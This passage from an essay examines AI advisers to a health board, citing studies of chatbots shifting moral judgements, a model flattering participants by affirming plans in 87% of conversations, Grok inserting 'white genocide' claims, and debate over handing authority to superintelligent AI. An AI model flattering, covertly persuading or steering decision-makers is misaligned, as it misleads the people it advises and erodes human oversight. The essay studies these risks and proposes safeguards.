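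In the second experiment, 274 Americans also rated 11 policies that the chatbots had not been built to argue about, such as mandatory vaccination. The researchers estimate that the rule-based chatbot strengthened people's attachment to rules, which made them less willing to vote for each of the 11. The other chatbot had no such effect. An adviser might therefore influence the board's choice of aim through conversations about something else. For example, members who had spent months discussing staff discipline with a rule-based AI might come to the budget meeting more convinced that a health service must never leave a treatable patient without help.

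Smaller or less complete experiments support the same conclusion. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate the immorality of acts such as promoting an incompetent relative. On a nine-point scale, a chatbot arguing for stricter judgements raised low ratings from an average of 3.2 to 4.4, and one arguing for leniency lowered high ratings from 7.5 to 7.1. Both changes lasted two weeks. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way without persuasion, but the researchers report checks that ruled out this explanation. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30% of participants reversed a moral judgement after an AI argued against it, but the experiment had no human persuaders for comparison.

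People also seem ready to accept AI as a moral adviser. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) compared ethical advice from GPT-4, an older model, with advice from the New York Times column The Ethicist. Their 187 participants, who included scholars and clergy, found the two about equally useful, and 57% preferred the AI's advice when they had to choose.

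However, trusting an adviser is different from doing what it recommends. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5 or another person, while others got no advice. Participants rated the AI as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But donations averaged £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none, differences small enough to be due to chance.

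The AI mostly went along with the people it advised, affirming their plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked the model to divide the money itself, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times, but the figures it suggested to participants averaged about £37. An adviser like this leaves the board in control but reassures it instead of advising it. The AI that raised money for Save the Children had instructions to persuade, and this one didn't. The experiments differ in other ways too, but together they suggest that an adviser's influence depends heavily on who instructs it and what they want.

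### Who appoints the adviser

Whoever controls the adviser may gain real authority over the board's decisions. For instance, if the national health ministry supplied every region with the same adviser, it could set regional priorities without formally taking the choice away from any board.

The developer has some of this control through training. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous moral dilemmas became more utilitarian, or more concerned with total well-being, from one version to the next. This change may have been unintended. For a board that relies on the advice, an upgrade can amount to replacing the adviser, even though the name stays the same. The contract could require the supplier to keep the old version running until the board has asked both versions last year's questions and published any differences in their answers.

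Suppliers can also change an adviser's instructions without retraining it. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began adding claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa to conversations about subjects such as baseball. A board would notice such a blatant change, but it might miss a slight change of emphasis. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to them.

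A supplier that depends on the board to renew its contract also has a financial reason to please the members. In the donation experiment, people who found an adviser more sycophantic also tended to find it less manipulative, so satisfaction surveys would probably reward flattery.

The public may object to having no say in this. After Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, acknowledged using AI for advice, critics said they "didn't vote for ChatGPT" (The Washington Times, 2025). Austin (2026) argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that AI governance should be representative, transparent and accountable. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to set the pace of AI development. A regional assembly of patients and taxpayers could similarly choose the health service's adviser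 or approve its replacement. Its members would need expert help to compare the candidates, and somebody would have to choose the experts.

The board needs to see the adviser's reasons to disagree with them, and patients need to see them to judge whether the board should have disagreed. Some reasons may rest on medical records or suppliers' confidential prices that can't be made public. An outside auditor could read the full version of the reasons and confirm that the published version left out nothing important.

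### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI companies argued publicly about a more drastic change, in which people would hand decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to such systems. People who hold this view compare the handover to adopting self-driving cars. They argue that once AI is demonstrably better at preventing disasters or curing diseases, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical.

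Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek).

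On the day the Axios story appeared, Amodei called the suggestion that he wanted people to surrender their free will "absurd" and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He opposes AI governing society, but thinks it is desirable in many cases for AI to complete a task such as designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, adds that Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its original report.

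Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has criticised the "silent consensus" that AI will end up running companies and governments. In a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes one such person, an AI developer who could see no other future for humanity, although he would have preferred a different one. Ball argues that AI has displaced people more slowly than believers in the consensus would have predicted. He concedes that he could be wrong if companies run by AI start to beat human competitors.

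The executives who spoke publicly all want people to keep formal authority, but that does not settle who will have real authority. Amodei's distinction is hard to apply to goal advice, because writing a recommendation is a task an AI can complete from beginning to end, yet a board that adopts every recommendation has let the AI govern. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that people will stop understanding finance, politics and science. They could then keep every formal power and still have little choice but to approve what AI recommends.

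### Keeping real authority with the board

The board could consult several advisers from different suppliers, perhaps in a debate, so that no supplier could control the decision alone. But different models make many of the same mistakes, and the board might scrutinize a unanimous recommendation even less than a single adviser's. When the advisers disagreed, the board might follow the most persuasive one. Giving them all the same word limit would reduce the advantage of making many claims.

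Publishing the adviser's reasons would let outsiders check them. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the principal can verify once it is supplied, from soft information, which the principal must take on trust. If the adviser claims that 40 patients will die without treatment and names the trial behind the figure, a doctor can look it up. However, the published reasons may omit what actually produced the recommendation, and a long list may persuade people even if it is inaccurate. A "comply or explain" rule can also make rubber-stamping more attractive, because the board has to explain itself only when it rejects the advice. The board should also have to give its own reasons for accepting advice.

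The health service could also have the adviser set out the options and their likely consequences without recommending anything. Forethought's *Angel-on-the-shoulder AI tools* describes two roughly similar designs. "Deep briefing" summarises the main considerations and trade-offs, and "reflection scaffolding" asks people probing questions and pushes back where that would help. A disinterested predictor could supply the probabilities of each option's consequences.

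If a hospital board barred its AI adviser from recommending a goal, the adviser would still influence the choice through the options and measures it presented. It might offer five options, four of which shortened waiting lists, or count patients treated but not deaths prevented. The board can limit this influence by adding its own options and choosing the measures before the adviser starts work. Barring recommendations would also mean the board lost a frank warning that its favourite aim was a bad one, and a member who wanted a recommendation could ask another AI at home.

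Finally, the board could practise deciding without the adviser. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) describes research by Benjamin Boudreaux and Alvin Moon on how people could gradually lose the ability to set and pursue their own goals as they leave more decisions to AI. Boudreaux warns that there may be no clear moment when this happens. The board could look for signs of this loss by taking a provisional vote before reading each recommendation and deciding a few randomly chosen questions without AI advice. Comparing the provisional and final votes would show how often the advice changed the result.

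Practising without the adviser makes the board's decisions worse. In the earlier example, a decision made that way was worth 0.20 to the board instead of 0.73, though more research would narrow the gap. The board would be tempted to practise only on minor questions, which might not prepare it for the main one. Counting changed votes also can't distinguish good advice from mere persuasion. The count would be the same whether the board switched because it learned that a drug's free supply ends in June, which is a good use of an adviser, or because it read 37 claims that nobody checked.
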